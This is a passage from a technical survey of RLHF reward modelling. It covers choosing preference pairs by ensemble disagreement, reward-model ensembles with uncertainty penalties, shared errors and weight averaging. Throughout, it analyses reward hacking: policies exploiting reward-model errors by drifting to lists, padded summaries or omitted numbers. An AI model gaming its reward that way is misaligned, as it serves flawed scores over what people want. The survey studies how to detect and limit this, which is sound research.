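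For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. Every head predicts the probability that one answer in a pair will beat the other, and the pair whose predictions vary most goes to the labeller. If all the heads predict about 90%, the variance is close to zero and the label will probably confirm their prediction. If half predict 90% and half 10%, the variance is 0.16 and the label will contradict one half of the heads. The method also passes over pairs for which every head predicts exactly 50%, because their variance is zero too.

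In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about the water in vegetables is positive or negative. The heads disagreed least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most on "positive" and "Neutral." They had not yet been trained on any labels, so their disagreement could only have reflected how different the answers were. Early in training, then, much of the benefit may come simply from not asking people to compare two versions of the same answer.

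The heads affect only which pairs people label. A separate head supplies the score that trains the policy. The method does not lower the reward of disputed answers, although disagreement is more commonly used that way.

### The tenfold gain and the thousandfold projection

The information-directed method matched the offline method's win rate with fewer than 20,000 labels, where the offline method used 200,000. The win rate is the average probability that the trained policy's answer would beat the starting model's, measured on 1,000 new prompts. The same Gemini-based reward model supplied both the labels and these probabilities, so the result shows how quickly the policy learned that model's preferences, including any that people don't share.

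Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would do the work of a billion collected offline, a 1,000-fold gain. They fitted the same type of curve to both methods:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^−b

where n is the number of labels. The win rate is 50% when n equals a, and b sets how quickly it approaches 100%. The researchers fitted a and b separately for each method.

No run used more than 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the information-directed curve to five times that number and the offline curve to 5,000 times. The projection is also very sensitive to the fit. On these curves, the number of offline labels needed to match n information-directed labels grows as n^c, where c is the ratio of the two values of b. A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies that c is about 2.2. The gain at a million labels would be about 230 if c were 1.8, and about 3,500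 if c were 2.5.

The formula also assumes that both methods would reach a 100% win rate with enough labels. By Ackermann and colleagues' argument, the offline method might level off below that, since all its labels are on the starting model's answers. In that case, it might never match the other method, however many labels it had, and the gain would have no finite value. Unlike the tenfold gain, which was measured, the thousandfold gain is little more than a guess.

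### How much comes from frequency and how much from choosing pairs

In Asghari and colleagues' plots, all three other methods beat the offline method, and the information-directed method does best. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter that reviews the paper, concludes that periodic and online updates help but don't match the information-directed method. Choosing pairs therefore adds something on top of frequent updates, but the paper gives a figure only for the full information-directed method's gain over the offline one, not for each contribution separately.

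Comparing the online and information-directed methods is a fairly good test of whether it helps to choose which pairs people label, because both methods train the policy in nearly the same way. The information-directed reward model has a larger main head, but the researchers report that a head of this type did not improve the other methods.

The comparison between the periodic and online methods is a much poorer test of frequency, because the online method also uses the nudge and trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers instead of only on random pairs. At the headline figure of 20,000 labels, the periodic method is still identical to the offline method, because its first refresh comes after 25,600 labels. A comparison at that point can't show whether updating every 64 labels is better than updating every few thousand.

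For the same reasons, the tenfold gain does not measure the value of fresh labels alone. The DeepMind method also uses uncertainty estimates, a KL term and the nudge. All four methods use the KL term, so comparing them does not show how much that term contributes. A useful control would have run the online method's policy training with a reward model fitted only to labels on the starting model's answers.

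Updating after every batch would also be harder with human labellers. The simulated labeller responded almost at once, but Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, assume that comparing two summaries takes a person five minutes. At that rate, 64 people working at the same time would need at least 26 hours to label 313 batches of 64, not counting the time they would spend waiting for each update. Quality control is also harder, as Ziegler and colleagues found. Updating every few hundred or few thousand labels might be a sensible compromise, but Asghari and colleagues did not test any such intervals.

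### Choosing answers with SEA

Several earlier methods also combined continuous updates with a choice of which pairs to label. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of these, SEA, which also puts an ensemble of small heads on one language model. For each prompt, SEA picks one head at random and takes the answer that head scores highest, a technique known as Thompson sampling. A labeller then compares this answer with a second one, chosen because the heads disagree most about its chance of beating the first.

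Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summaries of Reddit posts, using policies with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. A reward model provided the labels. They trained the policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two similar methods, which learn from labelled pairs without training on a reward model's scores. With DPO, SEA needed between a fifth and half as many labels as online training on random pairs to reach the same win rate.

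They also compared rules for choosing the pair. Labelling the most disputed pair, as the DeepMind method does, improved the final policy faster than comparing two answers that both seemed good. SEA's rule worked better still, but it might not have beaten DeepMind's in DeepMind's experiment, because the models, tasks and policy training methods were all different.

### Sending only disputed prompts to the labeller

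AERO, which Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, built on SEA, also chooses which prompts need a label at all. Each batch goes through these steps:

1. The policy writes 20 answers to each of 128 prompts.
2. Each of the ensemble's 20 heads casts a vote for the answer it scores highest.
3. The vote entropy of a prompt is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of votes for answer j. It is 0 if all the heads choose the same answer, 0.69 if they split evenly between two, and 3.0 if every head chooses a different one.
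4. A standard thresholding technique from image processing divides the batch into prompts with high and low vote entropy.
5. For prompts with high vote entropy, the labeller compares two answers chosen in much the same way as in SEA. For the others, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about.
6. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the labeller's choices, so that it does not learn from its own mistakes.

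A reward model with 8 billion parameters again served as the labeller, always choosing the answer it scored higher. As an outside check, the researchers used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The win rates below are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, and the number of labels for each run is in brackets.

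| Policy | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and less than half as many as online DPO. It clearly outperformed SEA only on the Qwen model. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the differences disappeared. After a correction for style, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.0% before training, 17.7% with online DPO, 15.8% with SEA and 17.2% with AERO, and the margins of error overlapped widely.

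Singhal and colleagues ran a control that nearly isolates the effect of disagreement. They sent the same share of prompts to the labeller but picked them at random, leaving everything else unchanged. In three pairs of runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, AERO had a higher average win rate at every label count both versions reached. The gain therefore came from the choice of prompts, not just from labelling fewer of them. The reward model that supplied the labels also judged this test, so the result has the same limitation as DeepMind's.

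Another experiment suggests that AERO was still using more labels than it needed. A version that sent only the most disputed 15% of prompts to the labeller used 10,400 labels and reached a 66.2% win rate against the starting model. Sending the most disputed 65% gave 66.8% with 39,800 labels, and AERO's automatic threshold gave about 64% with 27,000. The researchers ran each fixed-share version only once, so differences of a point or two may be chance. But nearly four times as many labels brought almost no improvement. Perhaps the most disputed prompts carry most of the useful information, or perhaps 10,000 labels on any prompts would have been enough. Labelling a random 15% would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers ran the random control only at AERO's usual share.

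Nearly a quarter of the labels the policy received from the ensemble were wrong by the labeller's standard. The researchers sent 6,381 of the ensemble's pairs to the labeller as a check, and the two agreed on 76.4%, even though these were the pairs the ensemble was most confident about.

AERO also replaces some of the labelling with computing. These are the totals for three runs with the 1-billion-parameter model:

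| Method | Answers generated | Labels | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 384,000 | 192,000 | about 67 |
| SEA | 3.84 million | 135,900 | about 170 |
| AERO | 3.84 million | 81,800 | about 160 |

Most of AERO's extra computing goes to generating 20 answers per prompt instead of two and scoring them with the ensemble. AERO used 110,200 fewer labels than online DPO and about 93 more GPU-hours, saving roughly 1,200 labels per extra GPU-hour. With the same amount of computing, online DPO did better at first, but AERO overtook it after about 12 GPU-hours per run.

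### Why choosing pairs has sometimes failed

Gleave and Irving had tested a similar idea with real human labels and found no significant benefit. They trained an ensemble of reward models, each with 417 million parameters, on comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. At each step, they drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the human label for one of them, up to a total of 4,096 labels. They tried three rules for choosing that pair: the one closest to a predicted tie, the one on which the ensemble disagreed most, and Thompson sampling. None of these rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing pairs at random.

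To find out why, they trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it as a labeller whose probabilities they knew exactly. The ensemble's disagreement about a pair predicted its error poorly. The correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The researchers suspect that the members were too similar, because they all started from the same pretrained model and initially differed only in their final layer.

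The heads in the DeepMind ensemble also share one main network, but its fixed random parts are meant to keep their predictions different until they have learned from enough labels. Other evidence suggests that the method of estimating uncertainty matters. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), choosing comparisons with an ensemble clearly beat choosing them at random, but choosing them with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to get varied predictions, did not. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compared uncertainty methods for reward models, found that the model's size and starting point mattered most.

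Gleave and Irving could also choose only from existing summaries, whereas the DeepMind method chooses from 120 pairs of new answers to each prompt. Gleave and Irving note that this restriction may understate the benefit of choosing, since newly written pairs might be more informative. But choosing well may help even if the policy stays fixed. In an earlier DeepMind project, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) updated only the reward model and still needed far fewer labels.

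Gleave and Irving's test may also have had little room to show a difference. Even after training on all of the more than 90,000 labels, their reward model of this size predicted only 62% of human choices. The later studies measured policy quality, which can improve even if the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs barely changes.

Human inconsistency is the most worrying difference for anyone hoping to repeat the later results with people. SEA's main experiments and AERO used labellers that never contradicted themselves. The DeepMind labeller did contradict itself, but only in the random way that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. Gleave and Irving found that people disagreed much more on some pairs than on others, and they think this made the rule that picked predicted ties choose poorly.

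Continuous updates don't guarantee that choosing pairs will help either. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, ran online DPO on models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that choosing pairs gave no consistent gain over random choice. It also made each cycle of labelling and updating take about 20 times as long. It helped mainly with a fragile 2-billion-parameter model, where some of the runs trained on random pairs lost much of their general ability and the other runs did not. However, their method picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were most unpredictable, and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. A large predicted difference often means that the winner is already clear, so this is a weak test of choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement. SEA's researchers had tested a similar method, which helped their smallest model but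 hardly helped the largest.

Choosing which answers to label by ensemble disagreement seems to save labels when the ensemble is good and the policy supplies new answers. The random-routing control is the most direct evidence for this, and the DeepMind result also supports it. It is still unknown whether the saving would be nearly as large with human labellers.

### Errors that disagreement cannot find

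A choice based on disagreement can miss mistakes that all the heads share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show this by splitting each model's error into a shared part c and an individual part u. For J models with independent individual errors of equal variance:

- average disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × variance of u
- variance of the average score's error = variance of c + (variance of u)/J

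The shared part does not appear in the first formula. If every head overrates long answers by the same amount, disagreement between the heads won't reveal the problem. Heads on one network are especially likely to share such errors. The DeepMind method still collects a label for every prompt, which gives the labeller some chance to correct them. AERO is more exposed because it doesn't send the labeller prompts on which the heads agree. For those prompts, the policy learns from the ensemble's own labels instead. Sending a small random sample of them to people, much as Singhal and colleagues did in their check, would help catch shared errors.

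Researchers also disagree about near-ties. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour labelling pairs whose winner is still in doubt, and argue that a wide range of predictions is not enough to make a pair worth labelling. If the plausible chances of the first answer winning run from 60% to 95%, the range is wide, but the first answer is already the likely winner. If they run from 45% to 55%, the range is much narrower, yet either answer could be the better one. Zhao and Jun's methods improved on several existing ones in tests with real preference data.

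AERO does nearly the opposite. It discards pairs for which the heads typically predict a 29% to 71% chance that a given answer is preferred. The rationale is that labels on such pairs would be mostly noise. This filter brought only a small gain in AERO's experiments, where the labeller had no noise to filter out. Zhao and Jun's theory allows for random choices but assumes that they follow a known formula. With real people, a predicted near-tie may be a pair that the reward model has not yet learned to rank, which is worth labelling, or one on which people disagree, which is not.

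## Reward model ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Developers can use disagreement between reward models to change the reward, as well as to choose which answers people label. Several reward models score every answer the policy writes, and a rule combines their scores into one reward. If one member of this ensemble overrates a strange kind of answer and the others do not, the combined score is lower than that member's, so the policy gains less by writing such answers. The method needs no new labels, but reward models trained on the same labels often make the same mistakes, and combining their scores does not remove these shared mistakes.

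### Building an ensemble

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes, so developers have to vary how they build them. The simplest method that *RewardUQ* surveys is to train the same pretrained model several times on the same labels with different random seeds. The seed sets the order of the labels and the starting parameters of the final layer, which outputs the score. Some researchers also train each member on a different random resample of the labels. Members differ more deeply if each starts from its own pretraining run, but that repeats the stage of training that takes the most compute. The ensembles that need the least compute share one main network, and each member has only its own small head or a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the network's layers.

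Ensembles that share one network to save compute depend heavily on that network. In *RewardUQ*'s tests, small heads did well on a network already trained as a reward model, but on a general-purpose network they did worse than adapters. No method was best on every dataset and model size. The tests measured the accuracy and calibration of predictions about fixed pairs of answers, and no policy was trained against the scores.

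The members' scores also need a common zero point. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores, so one member could add 5 to its score for every answer to a prompt without changing any of its predictions. The average would still rank the answers in the same order, but the lowest score would nearly always come from the member with the lowest zero point, so the ensemble would behave much like that member alone. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, addressed this by adding a small multiple of (r(chosen) + r(rejected))² to the training loss, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero.

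### Three rules for combining the scores

Most researchers combine the members' scores, r₁ to r_k, by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Wolf and colleagues used the mean and the minimum for reward models from different rounds, but in the experiments below all the members learn from the same labels. The version with a penalty is the variance rule:

reward = mean − λ × variance

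where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The deduction is an uncertainty penalty, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same prompt:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Variance rule, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.004 | 2.0 |
| B | 4.0, 3.8, 0.5, 3.9, 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.548 | 1.3 |

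B has the higher mean, because its three very high scores outweigh its two low ones. A has the higher minimum, and the variance rule also ranks A first for any λ above about 0.24. Some researchers use the median instead, which puts B ahead by a wider margin than the mean does (3.8 to 2.0).

Which rule is right depends on why the members disagree. If B repeats a phrase that three of the members overrate, the minimum and the variance rule keep the policy from learning to repeat it. If B is an unusually good answer of a kind that was rare in the other two members' training data, the same rules train the policy to avoid it. The minimum can keep a bad answer's score low as long as one member doesn't overrate it, but it also gives a good answer a low score if just one member underrates it.

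### The first experiment, with simulated labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues were the first to test whether ensembles reduce overoptimisation in language models, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Following the gold and proxy method, they used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. Human labellers often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, so they also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels wrong. They trained five proxy reward models on each version, changing only the seed. Most of their results come from proxies with 44 million parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion.

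With best-of-n sampling, up to n = 12,500, all three rules beat the average single reward model. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones (the paper's abstract gives 70%). These percentages depend on the arbitrary zero point of the gold model's scale, so the shapes of the curves are better evidence. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually declined with the mean rule, but not with the minimum or variance rule within the range tested.

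Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to stop overoptimisation, which held the policy back so much that its final gold score was considerably lower. In practice, the ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before the scores became unreliable.

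The researchers also tracked how much the members' scores varied as the policy trained. Under the mean rule, the variance nearly tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5 times with noisy labels, from a much higher starting level. Under the variance rule with λ = 0.1 and noisy labels, it rose by only about 20%. So a policy trained on the mean moved towards answers the members disagreed on, and the penalty largely prevented this. Ensembles of four did almost as well as ensembles of five and noticeably better than ensembles of three, and most reasonable values of λ worked. The gains also held for reward models with 1.3 billion parameters.

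However, ensembles are especially well suited to handling label noise. Members with different seeds can fit the wrong labels in different ways, which would explain why the variance started so much higher, and combining their scores cancels some of these errors. Real labellers also have consistent habits. The labellers in Ziegler and colleagues' project preferred summaries that copied whole sentences, and every member of an ensemble trained on their labels would have learned the same preference. Comparing scores with the gold model's can't reveal this kind of error, because the gold model defines what counts as correct.

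### Ensembles trained on human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google trained reward models on human labels for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For a third task, writing factually accurate news summaries, they trained the reward models to predict whether one text follows from another.

The researchers pretrained a T5 language model five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in their seed, which changed the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained each model as a reward model five times, again with different seeds. With 25 reward models for each task and size, they could compare ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run with ensembles whose members did not.

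The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out labels. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more when the researchers used them to select answers. When two models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% of the time if they did not.

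The models also scored one another's choices. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the summary it scored highest out of 64, its own score averaged 2.88, compared with 2.63 from models from the same pretraining run and 2.35 from models from other runs. Scores from the same pretraining run therefore exposed less than half as much inflation as scores from other runs. This strengthens the doubt about Anthropic's split-label test, since both reward models in that test came from the same pretraining.

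Eisenstein and colleagues next compared ensembles of five. These are the win rates of the best of 64 summaries against the starting model, using the mean rule:

| Reward model size | Single model | Five members, same pretraining | Five members, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

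At every size, ensembles of reward models with different pretraining improved on the single model by about twice as much as ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Only models judged the results. The judge for this comparison was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human labels as the ensembles. A second judge, PaLM 2, was not trained on those labels. It gave the same ranking for summaries but found no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble for assistant answers.

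In reinforcement learning, the ensembles with different pretraining could make use of a weaker KL penalty. The next table gives the larger T5 model's average score for policies that trained on summaries against 770-million-parameter reward models, again with the mean rule:

| KL penalty β | Single model | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
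| 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

Reducing β from 0.03 to 0.01 made the summaries worse in the first two columns and better in the third. With the smallest reward models, the same change made the summaries worse in all three. These scores may also be too high, because a judge trained on the same labels as the reward models probably makes some of the same mistakes. When PaLM 2 was the judge, win rates in reinforcement learning fell at high KL divergence even in some cases where they did not fall with the T5 judge.

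The labels don't determine how a reward model should score unfamiliar answers, so models with almost the same accuracy on the label data can score those answers differently. Their scores depend partly on what they learned in pretraining. This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation of their negative result.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama tended to prefer words about individual achievement, and models built on Gemma words about relationships. One developer had trained both kinds on the same preference data, and the Gemma version scored variations of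 "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues then trained more reward models on both base models, with identical data and settings, and found that the difference was surprisingly durable. They did not test ensembles, but an ensemble built entirely on one of these base models would probably share its bias.

### A formula that gives all three rules

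The two experiments support different rules. Coste and colleagues found that the mean failed with noisy labels, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that it usually did best or nearly so. With 3-billion-parameter models and different pretraining, the mean reached a 90.0% win rate on summaries and the minimum 88.3%. With the smallest models, the minimum did slightly better, at 72.7% to the mean's 72.1%. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance is a bigger problem in small models. That would also fit Coste and colleagues' result, since most of their reward models were even smaller and had learned from noisy labels.

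In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three rules from one formula, which helps to explain when each is suitable. They treat the members' scores as a range of possible values for an answer's true reward, each equally likely at first. An imaginary adversary can then shift weight towards the lower scores to reduce the expected reward. The adversary pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between the shifted weights and the equal ones. The worst outcome it can produce is

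reward = −β log[(e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−r_k/β)) / k]

If β is very large, shifting any weight costs too much, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches 0, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. In between, the reward is approximately

mean − variance / (2β)

which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). This is exact if the possible rewards follow a normal distribution. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β as in the KL penalty, so that developers don't have to choose λ separately, though they note that the two values could differ.

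Applied to the earlier example, the formula gives these rewards:

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | A, full formula | B, full formula | B, variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.98 | 0.66 | −10.14 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives B a reward of about −10, although no member scored it below 0.5. Hahami and colleagues point out that when β is small, the penalty can push the reward below anything the members' scores could justify. They still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score. Even the variance is hard to estimate from so few scores, and with five members its typical error is about 71% of its true value.

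The link between λ and the KL penalty also fits poorly with the experiments. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in a run with a KL penalty of 0.01, where the formula implies λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for ensembles whose variance is a poor measure of uncertainty. Their paper contains no experiments, so it is unknown whether the formula's value works any better. They also show that averaging over the uncertainty, instead of guarding against it, gives the same formula with the signs reversed, so that disagreement raises the reward. Lowering the reward when the models disagree is sensible in RLHF because training favours whichever answers the reward model overrates.

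The choice of rule may matter less than having an ensemble at all. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to pick from 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, where they could check the answers exactly. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The mean picked a correct answer for 12, the minimum and the variance rule for 13 each, and the best single reward model for 9. These differences from the mean could easily be due to chance. The ensemble of five was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the single models were on average. The answers came from a very small language model that was right only 3% of the time, so the test is weak evidence about stronger policies.

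### Errors that every member shares

Even the ensembles with different pretraining failed in some obvious ways. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for features of the trained policies' answers that differed sharply from the label data:

- Assistant answers turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the label data had this format, and the share was the same for chosen and rejected answers. After training against the ensemble, it was about 50%.
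- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest stretch they shared with the original post also doubled. The labellers had only a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying.
- News summaries trained to be factual became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that says less has fewer chances to be wrong.

Policies trained against the individual members developed the same habits, so combining the members' scores could not prevent them, nor would adding more members with the same habits. The lists are especially revealing because the labels contained no overall preference for them.

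Afrin and Shihab describe the effect of shared errors with an effective number of members, a measure from survey statistics. If the errors of k reward models have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, then averaging the models reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models would. In one of their tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. At that value, averaging makes the typical error about 18% smaller than a single model's, whereas four independent models would halve it. The figure may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge. Any noise in that judge's scores looks exactly like an error that all the members share.

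*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) avoided that problem by checking language-model judges against known answers. It reports that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, with an average correlation between their errors of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. By the formula above, even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The judges answered fixed questions and no policy was being optimized against them, so the exact figures may not carry over to reward models used in training.

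### Why larger ensembles can still settle on the wrong reward

Averaging more reward models brings the ensemble's score closer to the average for their training recipe, which can still differ from what people want. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) treats each ensemble member as a random draw from all the reward models that a given training recipe could produce. Let r̄ be the average score over all of those models. As the ensemble grows, the true quality of a policy trained on the ensemble mean approaches that of a policy trained on r̄. The bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of members, so halving the bound takes four times as many members. If the recipe has no bias, r̄ equals the true reward, and the policy ends up as good as one trained on the true reward.

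This also helps explain why it is useful to pretrain the ensemble members separately. If they differ only in their fine-tuning seed, r̄ keeps any biases from their shared pretrained model. Varying the pretraining seed also averages those out. Biases from the labels, the architecture and the general kind of text used in pretraining remain.

The theory makes shared errors look more serious when the KL penalty is weak. The policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

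(its probability under the reference policy) × e^(r/β)

If the reward overrates an answer by 0.1, training multiplies that answer's odds relative to a correctly scored answer by an extra e^(0.1/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. This factor is 2.7 at β = 0.1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.01. In the experiments, an ensemble's main advantage was that it worked with a small β, but the errors it cannot remove have the largest effect when β is small.

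Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume that training finds this ideal policy. In their experiments, which did not include ensembles, reinforcement learning fell well short of it, so real policies may exploit errors less completely. The constant in their bound can also be enormous when β is small. The theorem is more useful for identifying what an ensemble converges to than for deciding how many members to train.

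Disagreement among ensemble members doesn't reveal errors they all share, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no other analysis of the ensemble's scores can either. If every member scores an answer 2.0, its true quality might be 2.0, or it might be 0 with every member overrating it by 2. More generally, adding any amount to an answer's assumed quality and subtracting the same amount from every member's error on that answer leaves the scores unchanged. Distinguishing accurate scores from shared errors requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a human label or a program that can check the answer. A stronger reward model helps only if its errors are unrelated to the ensemble's.

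### Disagreement after long drift

Methods that lower the reward where ensemble members disagree assume that large errors come with large disagreement. Singha (2026) states this assumption formally in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, which covers simple grid worlds and simulated robots. For language models, the assumption holds best early in training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about how to rank the policy's summaries as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining. Some of the damage from drift therefore shows up as disagreement.

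Citing earlier work, Eisenstein and colleagues note that disagreement among ensemble members is a good guide to uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers, but is too low for answers far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They warn that other ways of estimating uncertainty, including dropout, may have the same weakness.

The example of answer length shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose again that people like 200-word answers best and that the label data contains only answers of 50 to 150 words. Five straight-line reward models learn that longer is better. For every extra 100 words, they add 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 to the score. Compared with a 100-word answer, one that is d hundred words longer gets

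- a mean score of d
- a variance of 0.004d²
- a reward of d − 0.002d² under the variance rule with λ = 0.5

Disagreement grows with length, as it should, but this reward keeps rising until d = 250, an answer of about 25,000 words. The minimum, 0.9d, rises without limit. More labels on the old answers would bring the five slopes closer together and weaken the penalty further.

An uncertainty penalty also changes which errors the policy exploits. It lowers the reward for answers that only some members overrate, but barely changes the reward for answers that all of them overrate. As training continues, more of the remaining inflation is therefore likely to come from shared errors, so low disagreement late in a run is weak evidence that the scores are right. In Coste and colleagues' run, the penalty kept the policy among answers on which the members agreed, and the variance rose by only 20%,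 but it took the gold model's scores to show whether those answers were good.

After long drift, a developer therefore needs checks other than ensemble disagreement. Simple statistics can help. The share of answers formatted as lists and the length of summaries revealed problems in Eisenstein and colleagues' policies that the ensemble had missed, although the researchers had to think of measuring these features. They suggest developing methods that directly measure how far an answer is from the label data. New human labels are the most direct check, provided that some cover answers that every ensemble member scores highly.

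Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much if developers regularly retrained them on new labels. Wolf and colleagues' experiment doesn't answer this, because each member of their ensembles was trained on data from a different round. A direct test would train an ensemble of reward models on the same pooled labels in every round and compare the ensemble with a single reward model trained on those labels.

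## Weight averaging and the reweighting of old labels

Running an ensemble of large reward models takes a lot of compute. A developer who can run only one reward model and has no new labels can still improve it in two ways. Weight averaging trains several reward models on the same labels and averages their parameters into one model. Reweighting retrains a reward model on the old labels but gives some of them more weight, so that the data better resembles the policy's current outputs.

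### Making one reward model out of several

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, were the first to apply weight averaging to reward models. Their recipe has three steps:

1. Take one language model that has been through supervised fine-tuning and add a final layer that outputs a score. Train this layer first, with the rest of the network frozen.
2. Make M copies and train each on the same labels. The copies see the labels in different orders and use slightly different settings, such as the learning rate. They can also start from different checkpoints of the same fine-tuning run.
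3. Average the parameters, φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M, and use the result as the reward model.

Training takes M times as much work as for one model, but scoring an answer takes no more.

Weight averaging works here because copies of one pretrained model stay close enough together during fine-tuning that their internal units still correspond. Networks trained from scratch usually can't be averaged, even if they start from the same random parameters, because two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. If unit 1 responds to length and unit 2 to politeness in one network, and the other network has them the other way round, averaging produces two units that each respond to a mix of both. Ramé and colleagues checked that fine-tuned reward models can be averaged by mixing the weights of pairs of them in varying proportions. The mixed model was always at least as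 accurate as the average of the two models' accuracies, weighted in the same proportions, a property known as linear mode connectivity.

If the copies are close together, averaging their parameters is nearly the same as averaging their scores. Near the average φ, the score that copy i gives an answer is approximately

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ) + (φᵢ − φ) · (gradient of r at φ)

The differences φᵢ − φ sum to zero over all the copies, so the second term disappears from the mean, leaving r(φ), the score from the averaged model. In tests on summaries from unfamiliar policies, the two kinds of averaging had almost the same accuracy, and both improved on the individual models by less than a percentage point.

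### Label errors that only some copies learn

The approximation leaves out small differences between the two methods that mattered when some labels were wrong. Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and trained pairs of reward models with these labels. The averaged model memorised less of the training data than the two-member ensemble did. It reproduced fewer of the swapped labels and was slightly worse on the correct ones, but it was better on summaries from unfamiliar policies.

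To explain this, they analyse a simplified network with two layers. One layer detects features of an answer and the next turns them into a score. Suppose that each training run learns a given feature with probability p. With many copies:

- averaging the scores gives the feature a weight proportional to p
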